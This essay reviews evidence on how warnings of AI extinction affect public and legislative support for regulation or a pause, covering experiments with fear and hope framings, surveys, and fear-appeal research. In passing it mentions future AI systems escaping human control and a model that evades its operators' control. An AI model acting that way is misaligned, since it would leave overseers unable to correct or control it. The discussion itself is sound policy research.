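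Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) side with the critics. They point out that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the Center for AI Safety's warning of extinction in a speech to the European Parliament. Their main American example is SB 1047, a Californian bill that the same centre helped to draft. It would have required companies to test advanced AI models for safety and made them liable for harm. The legislature passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it. According to Bareis and colleagues, critics argue that such proposals have steered American debate towards speculative threats.

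These examples show that extinction warnings reached lawmakers. To show that the warnings also distracted them, Bareis and colleagues would need to identify work on present harms that was delayed or dropped as a result, such as a bill on police use of facial recognition that stalled because SB 1047 took up the committee's time. Their paper reviews 81 academic articles for the assumptions behind existential-risk scenarios, and that method can't show whether lawmakers neglected other work. SB 1047 is also some evidence against the claim that talk of extinction helps companies avoid regulation, because the bill would have imposed new legal duties on them.

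A researcher could test the claim about lawmakers more directly by counting the hearings, bills and staff hours devoted to extinction and to present harms in several legislatures before and after a surge in extinction warnings. If the warnings distract lawmakers, attention to present harms should grow more slowly in legislatures where politicians talked more about extinction. Nobody appears to have published such a study.

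### When would a distraction be a mistake?

Even proof that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms would not settle the argument, because the two sides disagree about how much attention extinction deserves. Suppose a committee replaced a hearing on biased hiring software with one on the loss of human control. Someone who thinks AI has no realistic chance of wiping out humanity would consider the new hearing a waste, while someone who puts the chance at 10% might think that even one hearing in ten is too few.

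Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it, and he accuses the editors of *Nature* of overlooking this. Anyone who wants to set extinction aside therefore needs very strong grounds for thinking it won't happen, and the other harm AI does today isn't evidence of that. A critic could accept the principle and still object that it only helps people decide when to take a risk seriously, not how much to spend on it. Price acknowledges that time and money are limited, and thinks this is a reason to study both kinds of risk together.

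How much preventing extinction competes with reducing present harms also depends on the remedy. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argue that tackling present problems could also help to prevent extinction. A law that made companies let independent inspectors test their systems might serve both aims, because the tests could uncover a biased hiring tool as well as a model that evades its operators' control. A limit on the computing power used to train the largest models would do much less for someone arrested because of a faulty face match, so lawmakers would need a separate law to address that harm.

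## Do extinction warnings raise support for regulation or a pause?

The few relevant experiments suggest that warnings of AI catastrophe raise support for both regulation and a pause in development, at least straight after people read them. Fear seems to matter most for a pause. Support for regulation also seems to depend on whether readers think regulation would work. Someone who accepts that AI could wipe out humanity might still want no new law because they doubt that any law would work.

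### Three articles about the same danger

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment that a master's student at the University of Oxford ran for a dissertation in 2023. The student randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. All three explained that AI was advancing fast and that future systems might become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, either because people misused them or because the systems escaped human control. The rest of the text differed:

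- The fear article dealt only with the risks.
- The hope article took a more optimistic view and described promising efforts to reduce the risks.
- The mixed article began with fear and moved on to hope.

The hope article was therefore still a warning, and the experiment compares ways of presenting the same danger. No article focused on present harms, so the results can't show whether an article about deepfakes or biased hiring software would have led to as much support for regulation.

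Participants rated the existential risk from AI from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high) and estimated how likely it was within five and ten years. The student took the wording of the policy questions from the 2023 poll by Rethink Priorities. One was about a federal regulator modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, and the other was about a six-month pause on some AI development, with a summary of opinions on both sides. Participants also said how likely they were to look for more information about AI risks, or start a conversation about them, in the next six months.

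| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Perceived existential risk | Highest after the fear article, then the mixed article, then the hope article |
| Support for a federal regulator | Higher than in the control group after all three articles, with no significant differences between them; highest on average after the hope article |
| Support for a six-month pause | Fear article had the strongest effect |
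| Intention to read or talk about AI risk | Higher than in the control group after the fear and hope articles, but the effects were small |

Among readers of the fear article, 9% called the risk extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group (roughly 27 people and 6, in groups of about 300). Readers were also only a third as likely as the control group to call the risk extremely low. A campaign that needs a few committed volunteers might care most about those 27 people, but one that needs a majority in an opinion poll might gain more from the readers who stopped thinking the risk was negligible.

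The mixed article, which started with alarm and ended with reassurance, did not produce the highest perceived risk or the most support for regulation or the pause. Campaign messages are often structured this way, but here the structure had no obvious advantage over either tone alone.

### Why did the hopeful article do as well as the frightening one?

The fear article frightened readers most, and participants who felt more fear tended to support a regulator more. Yet average support was slightly higher after the hope article than after the fear article, which suggests that fear isn't the only thing that makes people support regulation.

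The student's explanation is that the hope article made up for the missing fear because readers found it more credible and thought regulation more likely to be effective. Both beliefs were associated with higher support for a regulator. Feeling hopeful doesn't seem to have mattered. Readers could learn from the article that people were working on solutions that might succeed, even if it left them no more cheerful.

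An invented example shows how the two articles could have the same overall effect on support for a regulator. Suppose support is measured on a seven-point scale, and each article affects it through fear and through the belief that regulation works.

| Invented example | Through fear | Through belief that regulation works | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear article | +0.4 | +0.1 | +0.5 |
| Hope article | +0.1 | +0.4 | +0.5 |

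The two articles could each be raising support for a different reason, so similar totals wouldn't show that tone makes no difference. An article that combined their strengths might do better than either. The mixed article was an attempt at this, but it didn't produce significantly more support, perhaps because the hopeful ending calmed the fear that the opening had caused.

Support for a pause followed a simpler pattern and was higher among readers who felt more fear and lower among those who felt more hope. This helps explain why support was highest among those who read the fear article. The pattern makes sense if people see a pause as an emergency measure, because someone who has just read that promising safety work is under way has a reason to let it continue. By contrast, people can want a regulator either because they are alarmed or because they think the problem is manageable.

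People who felt strong fear or hope were more likely to say they would read and talk about AI risk. But these feelings may partly reflect an existing interest in AI. Someone who already finds AI fascinating will probably react more to any article about it, and will also be more likely to read another.

The articles may have raised support for a regulator by different amounts, even though the experiment found no significant difference between them. With about 300 people in each group, it had a good chance of detecting a difference between two articles only if that difference was at least 0.23 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). With a difference that size, if researchers picked one reader of each article at random, the reader of the more persuasive article would be more supportive about 56% of the time. The experiment could easily have missed a smaller advantage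 for hope or fear, which might still matter to a campaign that reached millions of people.

### How much can mediation analysis establish?

The explanations above rest on mediation analysis, a statistical method for estimating how much of a message's effect passes through an intermediate step, such as fear. In a simplified case with invented numbers, it works like this:

1. Compare the fear article's readers with the control group. The readers are 1 point more afraid on a seven-point scale.
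2. Compare people who read the same article with one another. Those who are 1 point more afraid support a pause by 0.5 points more.
3. Multiply the two figures. The estimated effect that passes through fear is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 points.
4. Subtract this from the article's whole effect. If the article raised support for a pause by 0.6 points, 0.1 points remain for everything else about it.

Random assignment supports the comparison in step 1 but not step 2, because the experiment didn't randomly assign how frightened readers felt. The more frightened readers may have differed from the rest before the experiment began.

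Suppose fear has no effect on people's views of a pause, but half the participants are wary of technology. Whatever they read, these participants feel 2 points more fear than the others and support a pause by 1 point more. Within an experimental group, each extra point of fear will then go with 0.5 points more support, as in step 2. The calculation will attribute 0.5 points of the article's 0.6-point effect to fear, even though the whole effect came from something else, such as the article's arguments.

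Researchers can reduce this problem by adjusting for wariness, but only if they have measured it. Cause and effect may also be reversed. People who already want a regulator may say that regulation works because they favour it, and people who agree with an article are likely to call it credible. The evidence that the hope article raised support for a regulator is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it did so by making regulation seem effective.

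A second experiment could test the student's explanation directly. Everyone would read a warning, and a random half would also read a paragraph of evidence that safety rules have worked in other industries, such as aviation. Researchers could also randomise whether the warning was frightening or restrained, which would give four groups. If the extra paragraph raised support for a regulator more than support for a pause, the explanation would look much stronger.

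Using several articles for each tone would also help. The Oxford experiment had only one per condition, as a reader from the Existential Risk Observatory pointed out, so the hope article might have done well because it was better written or had more convincing examples. The student agreed that the articles must have differed in other ways and said this was why participants reported their emotions. Those reports help separate an article's emotional effect from its other qualities, but only through the kind of comparison in step 2.

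The student acknowledged further weaknesses. This was a first study of its kind, done in a single summer, and it tested too many things without firm hypotheses. The student also struggled to choose between statistical analyses, called some of the work exploratory and urged caution in interpreting the results. With so many tests, some of the findings could be due to chance. That is less likely for the overall rise in support for a regulator, which appeared after all three articles, than for the finer distinctions between emotions.

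### Experiments on other dangers

The main text of Hoes and Gilardi's article doesn't report effects on policy support, so the other randomised evidence comes mainly from messages about less extreme dangers.

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021), an earlier experiment, came closer to warning of extinction, but its participants read only one sentence about AI. One version said that AI could make people safer and solve many of the world's problems. The other, which the researchers called the "Pandora's box" frame, mentioned many dangers and said that AI "could spell the end of humanity". Support for developing AI was 55% among people who read the warning, 59% among those who read the positive version and 58% among those who read neither. The researchers also showed some participants pictures of menacing film robots, friendlier personal robots or virtual assistants, but the pictures made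 no difference.

Longer articles had larger effects in an experiment funded by Georgia State University. In May 2024, researchers gave all participants, who were Americans, a one-sentence definition of AI. Some also read a mock news article of about 400 words on either AI's benefits or its risks. The two articles covered the same subjects. On education, for example, the benefits article described lessons adapted to each child, while the risks article warned that pupils might never learn to write and might spend more time with devices than with teachers. The risks article made a general case against AI, which included serious errors, surveillance and harm done by unfeeling robots, but did not warn of extinction.

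Its readers rated the importance of federal regulation 0.21 points higher than the control group did, on a scale from 1 to 7 (p = 0.008), which implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.05 to 0.37. They also agreed more strongly, by 0.31 points, that scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before releasing more AI applications. That statement is the closest the experiment came to asking about a pause. The article about benefits did not significantly change either answer, although the researchers had predicted that it would lower support for regulation.

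The Georgia State researchers excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had no article to read, so its hurried members stayed in the sample. If patient people are more supportive of regulation, part of the 0.21-point difference reflects who was excluded rather than what people read. The exclusion could also have hidden a small fall in support among readers of the article about benefits. Comparing the two groups of readers with each other would avoid this problem, because the same rule applied to both.

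Brodeur and colleagues also varied the messenger in their experiment on AI and the environment. They asked participants whether AI companies should face stricter environmental rules, on a scale from −100 to 100, and the control group averaged about 42. The table compares their results with those from the Georgia State experiment, with all figures shown as differences from the control group.

| Message | Belief that AI's effects will be good | Support for regulation |
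|---|---|---|
| Georgia State: benefits (scale 1 to 7) | +0.40 | No significant change |
| Georgia State: risks (scale 1 to 7) | −0.80 | +0.21 |
| Brodeur and colleagues: environmental benefits (scale −100 to 100) | +20.5 | −4.2 |
| Brodeur and colleagues: environmental harm (scale −100 to 100) | −29.4 | +5.4 |

The environmental paper's opening summary reports that positive messages lowered support for regulation, but the evidence for this is weak. Support fell 4.2 points after positive messages (p = 0.069) and rose 5.4 points after negative ones (p = 0.027). Both p-values come from one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. That choice is defensible because Brodeur and colleagues registered their predictions in advance, but the two-sided tests used in most of the other studies would double the p-values to about 0.14 and 0.05.

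The negative messages in the two experiments covered different subjects but had similar results. In both experiments, they worsened beliefs about AI's effects by 13% to 15% of the length of the scale, but raised support for regulation by only about 3%. People can evidently become much more pessimistic about AI without wanting many more rules. This may be partly because support for regulation was already high. Some people may also doubt that the government would regulate AI well, or may never have thought about what regulation would involve.

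A message may raise support more for a policy that it brings to mind. The positive environmental texts described how AI could save energy in buildings, and they raised support for subsidising AI-enabled heating and cooling systems by 15.4 points, far more than any message in the experiment changed support for regulation. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that the effect was large because the texts and the subsidy concerned the same thing. The same may be true of extinction warnings, which could explain why support for a pause rose in the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys, where several news items argued for one. An article that describes a catastrophe without proposing a remedy may do less to raise support for any particular law.

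### Do people who see more risk want more regulation?

Surveys without an experiment show a much stronger link between fear of AI and support for restricting it. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analysed answers that 1,099 American adults gave from May to July 2023. They measured perceived risk by averaging agreement with four statements. One was that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and the others were that it may harm the respondent, people in the United States or future generations.

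Perceived risk predicted policy views better than any other factor measured. An increase of one standard deviation in perceived risk was associated with 0.49 standard deviations more support for slowing AI development and 0.59 more for bans, including one on AI smarter than humans. Both figures adjust for age, income, politics, trust and several other characteristics. On the seven-point answer scales, each extra point of perceived risk went with about half a point more support for slowing AI down and 0.6 points more for bans.

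In the two experiments with negative messages, support for regulation rose by only about a fifth to a quarter of a point for each point that beliefs worsened. The questions differ too much for an exact comparison, but the survey figures probably exaggerate the effect of a warning. Someone who distrusts technology companies may both fear AI and want to restrict it, without either view causing the other. Some respondents also tend to agree with any statement they read. Because agreement with all four risk statements and all three ban statements indicated more fear or more support for restriction, this tendency would make the two appear more closely linked than they are.

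The survey can't isolate worries about extinction either, because Bullock and colleagues combined all four statements. People agreed least with the extinction statement, which averaged 3.9, just below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 5.1 for harm to future generations. The result could therefore mainly reflect more ordinary worries.

They also report that trust in government is associated with more support for restrictions, and trust in AI companies or AI systems with less. Trust in government had almost no relationship with support for either kind of restriction until they adjusted for the other kinds of trust, because people who trust the government also tend to trust AI companies. Among people who trust AI companies equally, those who trust the government more are more willing to restrict AI.

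Two of the three questions in this measure of trust asked whether governments have the power to regulate AI, so the result resembles the Oxford finding that people support a regulator more if they expect regulation to work. The new result is also only a correlation, but it makes the Oxford explanation somewhat more plausible because it comes from a separate sample and a different kind of study.

Results from other countries are mixed. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. People who saw AI as riskier again supported regulation more, but trust in government or technology firms made no significant difference.

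Their study includes an experiment, though not one on warnings. Respondents chose between pairs of proposed rules whose features varied at random:

- whether the rules aimed at safety or innovation
- whether governments or technology firms would write them
- whether they would apply nationally or internationally

Everyone first read a balanced account of AI's benefits and risks. Respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety, about four times the difference that either of the other features made. This preference was stronger among those who saw AI as risky, so a warning might affect which rules people want even where it can't add much to the number who want rules. The study didn't test this, because nobody in it received a warning.

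In Germany, support for legal requirements on AI was closely tied to political orientation and to whether people considered the European Union's planned AI law appropriate, too strict or not strict enough. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) found this in a June 2023 telephone survey of 1,506 people, using a statistical model that maps which answers depend on which others. The link with the planned law is unsurprising, since calling a law too weak nearly implies wanting legal requirements. But it suggests that people judge regulation partly as a political proposal and not only by how dangerous they think AI is.

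According to the student, for example, Republicans in the Oxford experiment saw more risk from AI than other participants did but were less supportive of regulating it. If that was because they distrusted federal agencies, frightening them further would not have removed the objection. For such an audience, as for the conservatives in Engagious's dial tests, the proposed remedy may matter more than the strength of the warning.

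## Does a hopeless message make people less willing to act?

Nobody appears to have studied this question with warnings about AI. The belief that people give up when they hear they are doomed comes mostly from research on health and climate messages. In that research, frightening messages work better when they describe an effective remedy. Researchers have rarely studied messages that cast doubt on the remedy, and there is little evidence that such messages make people less willing to act than they would be with no warning.

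### Bad, likely or unavoidable

A warning can cover how bad an outcome would be, how likely it is, and whether anyone can still prevent it. "AI could kill everyone" is about severity, "there is an even chance of that by 2050" is about likelihood, and "no law or treaty can stop it now" is about avoidability. Only the last claim is hopeless. A doctor who tells a patient that she will probably die within two years without surgery gives her terrible news but also a strong reason to have the operation.

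Most experiments on AI vary how severe or likely the harm is, not whether people can avoid it, so they don't show how people would respond to a hopeless message. Hoes and Gilardi compared headlines about extinction with headlines about lesser harms, and AI Impacts tested arguments meant to show that catastrophe was likely. The fear article in the Oxford experiment left out promising efforts to reduce the risk, but it didn't say that those efforts would fail. The news items that the Existential Risk Observatory tested included several that called for a pause or a shutdown, which implies that people can still avoid the danger.

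Menon and Zhang instead varied when AI would threaten jobs, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*. In March 2024 they randomly assigned Americans to read that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, while a control group saw no date. People who read that it was imminent were not significantly more alarmed than those given a distant date. The versions didn't differ in whether the job losses could be prevented, so this experiment also can't show whether a hopeless message makes people less willing to act.

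### How fear might turn into avoidance

The usual explanation for why hopeless messages might fail is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992. It concerns fear appeals, meaning messages that try to frighten people into following a recommendation. *Threat appeals reduce impulsive decision making associated with texting while driving* sets out the process roughly as follows:

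1. People first judge the threat, both how serious it is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems minor or remote, they do nothing.
2. If the threat seems large enough, they judge the remedy. They consider whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out.
3. If they think they can do something effective, they act against the danger. Witte calls this danger control.
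4. If they don't, they try to get rid of the fear instead, which Witte calls fear control.

A frightened driver may stop texting at the wheel if she believes she can, but if she doubts it, she may control her fear instead by persuading herself that she texts safely. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* describes other forms of fear control, including avoiding the subject, playing down the danger and rejecting the message.

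The model predicts that a hopeless message about AI can produce disbelief as well as resignation. Someone who calmly concludes that no law would help still believes in the danger but has no reason to write to her representative. If she is frightened and sees no way out, she may instead decide that the experts are exaggerating. This disbelief should weaken once people hear of a remedy they trust, unlike the avoidance of thoughts of death that Trippenbach and colleagues propose.

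The model is also hard to test with an ordinary survey, because two different reactions can produce the same answer. A reader who rates the risk of extinction at 1 out of 10 after an alarming article may have found the article unconvincing, or so frightening that she pushed it away. A researcher could begin to separate these reactions by measuring how frightened people felt while reading, or by checking whether information about a remedy makes them more willing to admit the danger.

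### What health messages show

Researchers have run experiments on fear appeals since the 1950s and have combined the results in several meta-analyses. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), the largest of those discussed here, covers 248 samples with 27,372 people. On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour 0.29 standard deviations in the recommended direction. At that effect size, a random person who saw the more frightening message would be closer to the recommended position than a random person from the comparison group about 58% of the time.

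Fear appeals had an effect of 0.43 when they included an efficacy statement, which assures people that the remedy works or that they can carry it out. Without one, the effect was 0.21. Tannenbaum and colleagues distinguish a strong prediction, that frightening messages backfire without efficacy statements, from a weak one, that the messages only work less well. The results support the weak prediction, and the researchers found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

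A message without an efficacy statement isn't necessarily hopeless, so this result is less reassuring than it sounds for anyone who wants to deliver grim warnings. A frightening leaflet about tetanus may not mention that the vaccine works, but most readers already believe it does. Tannenbaum and colleagues also grouped messages that ignored the remedy with messages that disparaged it.

Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, separated the effects of self-efficacy and response efficacy information. They analysed 158 comparisons between a fear appeal and a milder message or none, with a total of 19,736 people. The table shows the average effect on intentions and behaviour in standard deviations, with the number of comparisons in brackets.

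| Information in the frightening message | Whether the remedy works | Whether people can carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging | 0.35 (81) | 0.29 (44) |
| None | 0.18 (60) | 0.31 (104) |
| Discouraging | 0.23 (17) | 0.09 (10) |

Only encouraging information about whether the remedy works made a statistically significant difference. Messages that cast doubt on the remedy did about as well as messages that did not discuss it. The estimate for telling people that the action is difficult was lower (0.09), but it comes from only 575 people. Eight comparisons tested messages that were discouraging about both the remedy's effectiveness and the difficulty of acting, which is the nearest equivalent to hopelessness. The estimated extra effect of that combination was negative (−0.24), but its confidence interval runs from −0.62 to 0.13, so the data are consistent with either a serious loss of persuasiveness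 or a small gain. Bigsby and Albarracín say that more research is needed before anyone can draw conclusions about discouraging messages. They suspect that there are so few studies because researchers consider it unethical to undermine people's confidence in a remedy.

Even the discouraging messages were fairly mild. One pointed out that people can catch HIV while using a condom. Another described breast self-examination as difficult and less effective at finding cancer, and a third warned that admitting a problem to a stranger would be hard. Someone who learns that condoms sometimes fail still has a good reason to use one. None of these examples resembles the claim that everyone will die whatever they do.

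Tannenbaum and colleagues list the results of those three experiments, which show why the idea of a backfire persists. In all three, people who saw the more frightening message did worse than the comparison group when the information was discouraging (by 0.19, 0.19 and 0.60 standard deviations) and better when it was encouraging (by 0.76, 0.10 and 1.40). But the discouraging results come from 30, 55 and 22 people, and chance could explain them even if they were pooled. They are also more negative than the averages for all the discouraging messages, so someone who read only these three experiments would get too bleak an impression.

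#### Worse than what?

The claim that hopeless messages backfire can mean that they are worse than silence, or only that they are worse than the same warning with a remedy attached. The evidence for the second claim is much stronger. Bigsby and Albarracín found 19 comparisons, with 2,166 people, in which researchers varied the information about the remedy in frightening messages. Encouraging versions were more effective than the others by 0.79 standard deviations. The others included both discouraging messages and messages that ignored the remedy, so this doesn't isolate the effect of discouragement. Still, campaigners who have already decided to frighten people have a strong reason to describe something that would help.

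Other reviews find less support for using fear. *Threatening communication* (2013), by Peters, Ruiter and Kok, included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behaviour, and found six. In those, a greater threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high, and the effect was then 0.31 standard deviations. Witte and Allen's *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000) reports that strong fear combined with a weak remedy produced the most defensive reactions. This is compatible with the positive average effects in other reviews, because some people may reject a message while others follow its advice. The 2013 review covers few experiments, however, and the larger reviews rely partly on attitudes and intentions, which are easier to change than behaviour.

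Even studies of vaccination messages rarely measure behaviour, though researchers could check medical records. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviews 54 articles and finds generally favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one article measured behaviour, and in that study adding a fear appeal made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccination.

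#### From tetanus to AI

About 80% of the messages that Bigsby and Albarracín analysed concerned health. In the 11 comparisons on the environment and society, with 2,228 people, fear appeals had an average effect of only 0.06. One explanation is that people can protect themselves from tetanus with one visit to a clinic, but nobody can fix the climate alone. AI is like the climate in this respect, because a remedy such as a licensing law depends on legislators, companies and perhaps foreign governments. A frightened reader can therefore do less and has less control over whether the remedy works.

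However, hopeless messages might discourage people more about AI than about health. People who hear that a vaccine is useless can fall back on what they already believe about vaccines. *Are Fear Campaigns Effective for Increasing Adherence to COVID-Related Mitigation Measures?* reports an experiment with about 370 people that tried and failed to change whether participants thought protective measures worked. A more threatening article didn't raise their intention to comply either. Participants had presumably already made up their minds about masks and distancing. Few people have such settled views about whether an AI treaty would work, so a single article could have more effect.

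### The arithmetic of a lost cause

We can define the benefit of an action as the probability of disaster multiplied by the share of that probability the action would remove, so the benefit depends partly on how avoidable the disaster is. In this invented example, three readers consider the same campaign for an AI safety law.

| Reader | Believed chance of disaster | Share the law would remove | Benefit |
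|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20% | One quarter | 5 percentage points |
| Ben | 90% | One hundredth | 0.9 percentage points |
| Carla | 90% | One quarter | 22.5 percentage points |

Ben is far more pessimistic than Ana, yet he thinks the law would achieve less than a fifth as much. He would see as much benefit as Ana does if he thought the law could remove about 5.6% of the risk. Carla is as pessimistic as Ben about what happens without the law, but she has the best reason of the three to support it. A high probability of disaster therefore makes action more valuable, provided that people still believe the remedy can work.

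A campaign can accidentally convince people who are willing to act that action is hopeless. When an expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 90%, listeners may assume that the figure already accounts for everything governments are likely to try, and could reasonably conclude that the remedies don't work. But if the expert means 90% without a new law and far less with one, the estimate is a reason to support the law. The high estimates that Kestin and Soares collected at Harvard assumed unimpeded development, so they aren't evidence of hopelessness.

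The arithmetic leaves out most of what affects whether people act. Ana may see the larger benefit and still put off writing a letter because a 20% chance doesn't feel urgent. Ben may join a protest out of anger or duty, or because he doesn't want to face the danger alone. Or he may be too distressed to do anything.

It also treats the campaign as a single action, although each supporter contributes only a tiny part. If a million people share the credit for Ana's 5 points, each of them reduces the risk by 0.000005 points. Few people would sign a petition for so small a reduction, and those who do sign probably have other reasons. Ben's smaller figure isn't a reason to give up either, because cutting the chance of human extinction by 0.9 points would be enormously valuable. If he does nothing, it is more likely because of how he feels than because of this calculation.

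### Doom in climate messages

The closest test of a hopeless message comes from research on climate change. In three experiments, researchers gave US residents the same appeal with different endings. The pessimistic ending was bleak but allowed that things could still improve. The third experiment added a fatalistic ending, suggesting it was too late.

| Experiment | Participants | Endings | Main result |
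|---|---|---|---|
| Text and photographs | 200 | Optimistic, pessimistic | Perceived risk 5.20 and 5.66 on a scale from 0 to 7 (p = 0.055) |
| Video and text | 449 | Optimistic, pessimistic | Perceived risk 5.17 and 5.56 on the same scale (p = 0.032) |
| National sample | 1,115 | Optimistic, pessimistic, fatalistic | No difference in belief that one's own actions affect climate change (p = 0.76) |

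The two videos in the second experiment differed only in their last six seconds, although participants also read the closing text afterwards. Pessimistic endings made people feel more emotion in all three experiments and seem to have raised perceived risk slightly.

In the third experiment, which matters most here, people who read that it was too late agreed no less than others that their actions influence the climate. They should have agreed less if fatalism makes people feel powerless. The published statistics imply that no two groups' averages differed by more than about 0.05 points on the four-point scale. Allowing for chance, a true drop in agreement of more than about 0.2 points would be hard to reconcile with the data.

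But the fatalistic ending may not have seemed very fatalistic to readers. Participants rated how positive each ending was, and the averages were 4.52 for the optimistic ending, 3.36 for the pessimistic one and 2.98 for the fatalistic one. Readers evidently noticed little difference between being told that the outlook was bad and being told that it was too late. The experiment also measured participants' views of their own influence, not whether they would act. And because every participant read an appeal, it can't show whether any of the endings was better than no appeal.

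The researchers also concluded that bleak endings increase people's belief that their behaviour matters. They based this on a mediation analysis, in which the pessimistic and fatalistic endings raised that belief by about 0.1 points through stronger emotion. If that estimate is right, something else about the bleak endings must have lowered the belief by a similar amount, because the groups didn't differ overall. But the estimate may be wrong, because people who already feel responsible for the climate probably react more strongly to any appeal about it.

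A much larger study, published in 2024, suggests that the answer depends on what people are asked to do. Researchers tested eleven brief interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. A "doom and gloom" text about climate change increased willingness to share information the most, by 12.1%. Support for climate policy rose most, by 2.6%, after people wrote a letter to someone in a future generation. Participants could also do a tedious task to have trees planted, but none of the interventions made them do more of it, and several made them do less. Gloomy messages may therefore make people more willing to share information without making them put in more effort. However, the gloomy text was not a clean test of hopelessness, because a text can describe terrible effects without ruling out a remedy.

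A British survey suggests that despair may reduce support for action. *Climate policy support is linked to emotions* (2026), a press release from Anglia Ruskin University, says researchers asked 418 people about ten emotions they were feeling at that moment. People who felt more fear supported climate policies more, while those who felt more dread supported them less. The researchers describe dread as an overwhelming fear with a sense of inevitability, and suggest that it leaves people feeling powerless.

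Nobody in this survey saw a message, and the feelings didn't have to concern the climate; a person could have been dreading a medical appointment. The survey can't show that dread reduced support, because people in difficult circumstances may both feel more dread and object more to some of the policies, such as higher taxes on fuel and airlines. With ten emotions and several outcomes, a few links could also have arisen by chance. Sarah Gradidge, who led the study, nevertheless advises campaigners to evoke manageable levels of fear. A randomised experiment would be a much better basis for that advice.

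All of this evidence may transfer poorly to AI. People have heard about climate change for decades, and most can name something they could do about it, such as flying less. Climate damage also comes in degrees, so preventing some of it is worthwhile even after a target has been missed. But people who come to believe that extinction is certain can't hope to make it milder. Hopelessness could therefore do more harm in warnings about AI than in warnings about climate change, though this is a guess.

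### Does believing that AI is inevitable stop people wanting to restrain it?

No published experiment on AI, including those from 2026, appears to have randomly varied whether readers were told that catastrophe is avoidable. The claim that hopeless warnings about AI discourage action therefore rests on analogy. In the Oxford experiment, people who expected regulation to work were more supportive of a regulator. This is consistent with the claim, but it is a correlation, and none of the articles in the experiment was hopeless.

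Polls show that many people expect AI to advance and still want to restrain it. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, half of Americans thought "Expert-level AI" would arrive with minimal safeguards, and a majority thought superhuman AI would be developed. Yet nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers proved that advanced AI was safe. If 60% expect superhuman AI and 64% want a pause, at least 24% must hold both views. But telling a pollster you want a pause takes no effort, and people who expect AI to be built may not expect it to kill anyone.

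A belief in inevitability may be more of an obstacle among politicians. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses the US Senate's hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, in which industry witnesses frequently suggested that AI development was unavoidable. Senator Richard Blumenthal used the same idea to argue that pausing it was unfeasible. The transcripts can't show whether this belief shaped his position or gave him a convenient reason for it.

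The senator was talking about the technology, not about extinction, but beliefs about the two can combine. Soares's book argues that if anyone builds superhuman AI, everyone dies. A reader who accepts this and also believes that someone is bound to build it will reach the hopeless conclusion that everyone will die, which neither claim implies by itself. Anyone who makes the book's argument therefore has a particular need to dispute the claim that someone is bound to build superhuman AI.

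A simple experiment could test this. Researchers would randomly assign people to a control group that read no warning or to one of three groups that read the same warning with different endings. One ending would describe a treaty that could prevent the disaster, another would say nothing about prevention, and the third would claim that it was too late. Researchers would then offer everyone a real petition to sign. Comparing the "too late" group with the control group would show whether a hopeless warning makes people less willing to sign than no warning, and comparing it with the treaty group would show how much removing hope affects signing. If 20% of the treaty group and 15% of the "too late" group signed, researchers would need about 900 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

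Experimenters would be telling people that humanity is doomed, which raises the same ethical problem that seems to deter health researchers. They could attribute the claim to a real expert who holds that view, and afterwards explain the study's purpose and the range of expert opinion.

### The case for bluntness, and the case against

Some people who warn about AI believe the odds are terrible. For them, a cheerful tone would be deceptive, and listeners who noticed the mismatch might trust them less. Softer language may also fail to convey urgency. In the Oxford experiment, readers who felt more hopeful were less supportive of a pause. The climate activist Greta Thunberg argued for urgency at Davos in 2019, when she told her audience that she wanted them to panic rather than hope, and then to act as if their house were on fire.

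The Harvard results give some support to the case for bluntness. Although the audience was pessimistic after the talk, 96% agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority, so they evidently hadn't given up on the problem. But nearly all of them had agreed before the talk too, and Kestin and Soares didn't report whether anyone took any action afterward.

One argument against blunt warnings is that there is little evidence that the most frightening message persuades best. Tannenbaum and colleagues compared highly frightening messages with moderately frightening ones in 21 samples and found no advantage for either (−0.05, with a confidence interval from −0.34 to 0.24). Fear appeals had about half as much effect when they recommended something people had to keep doing (0.21) as when they recommended a single act (0.43). A campaign for an AI treaty might need supporters to stay involved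 for years, so frightening them into signing a petition may not be enough.

Much of this disagreement disappears once we separate how bad a disaster would be, how likely it is, and whether it can be avoided. A speaker can be blunt about the first two and still describe what would prevent the disaster. Thunberg's comparison works this way, because people who think their house is on fire usually believe they can put out the fire or escape.

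A speaker who knows of a remedy but doubts that governments will adopt it faces a harder problem, because confident talk of success would be dishonest. The speaker could still truthfully say that a ban would work if countries enforced it, and add that this looks unlikely. In the health studies, telling people that the remedy works helped, while reassuring them that they could carry it out made no detectable difference. This is some evidence that the speaker's message might still make people willing to act, but researchers have seldom tested the two kinds of information separately, and a ban is much harder to bring about than a vaccination.

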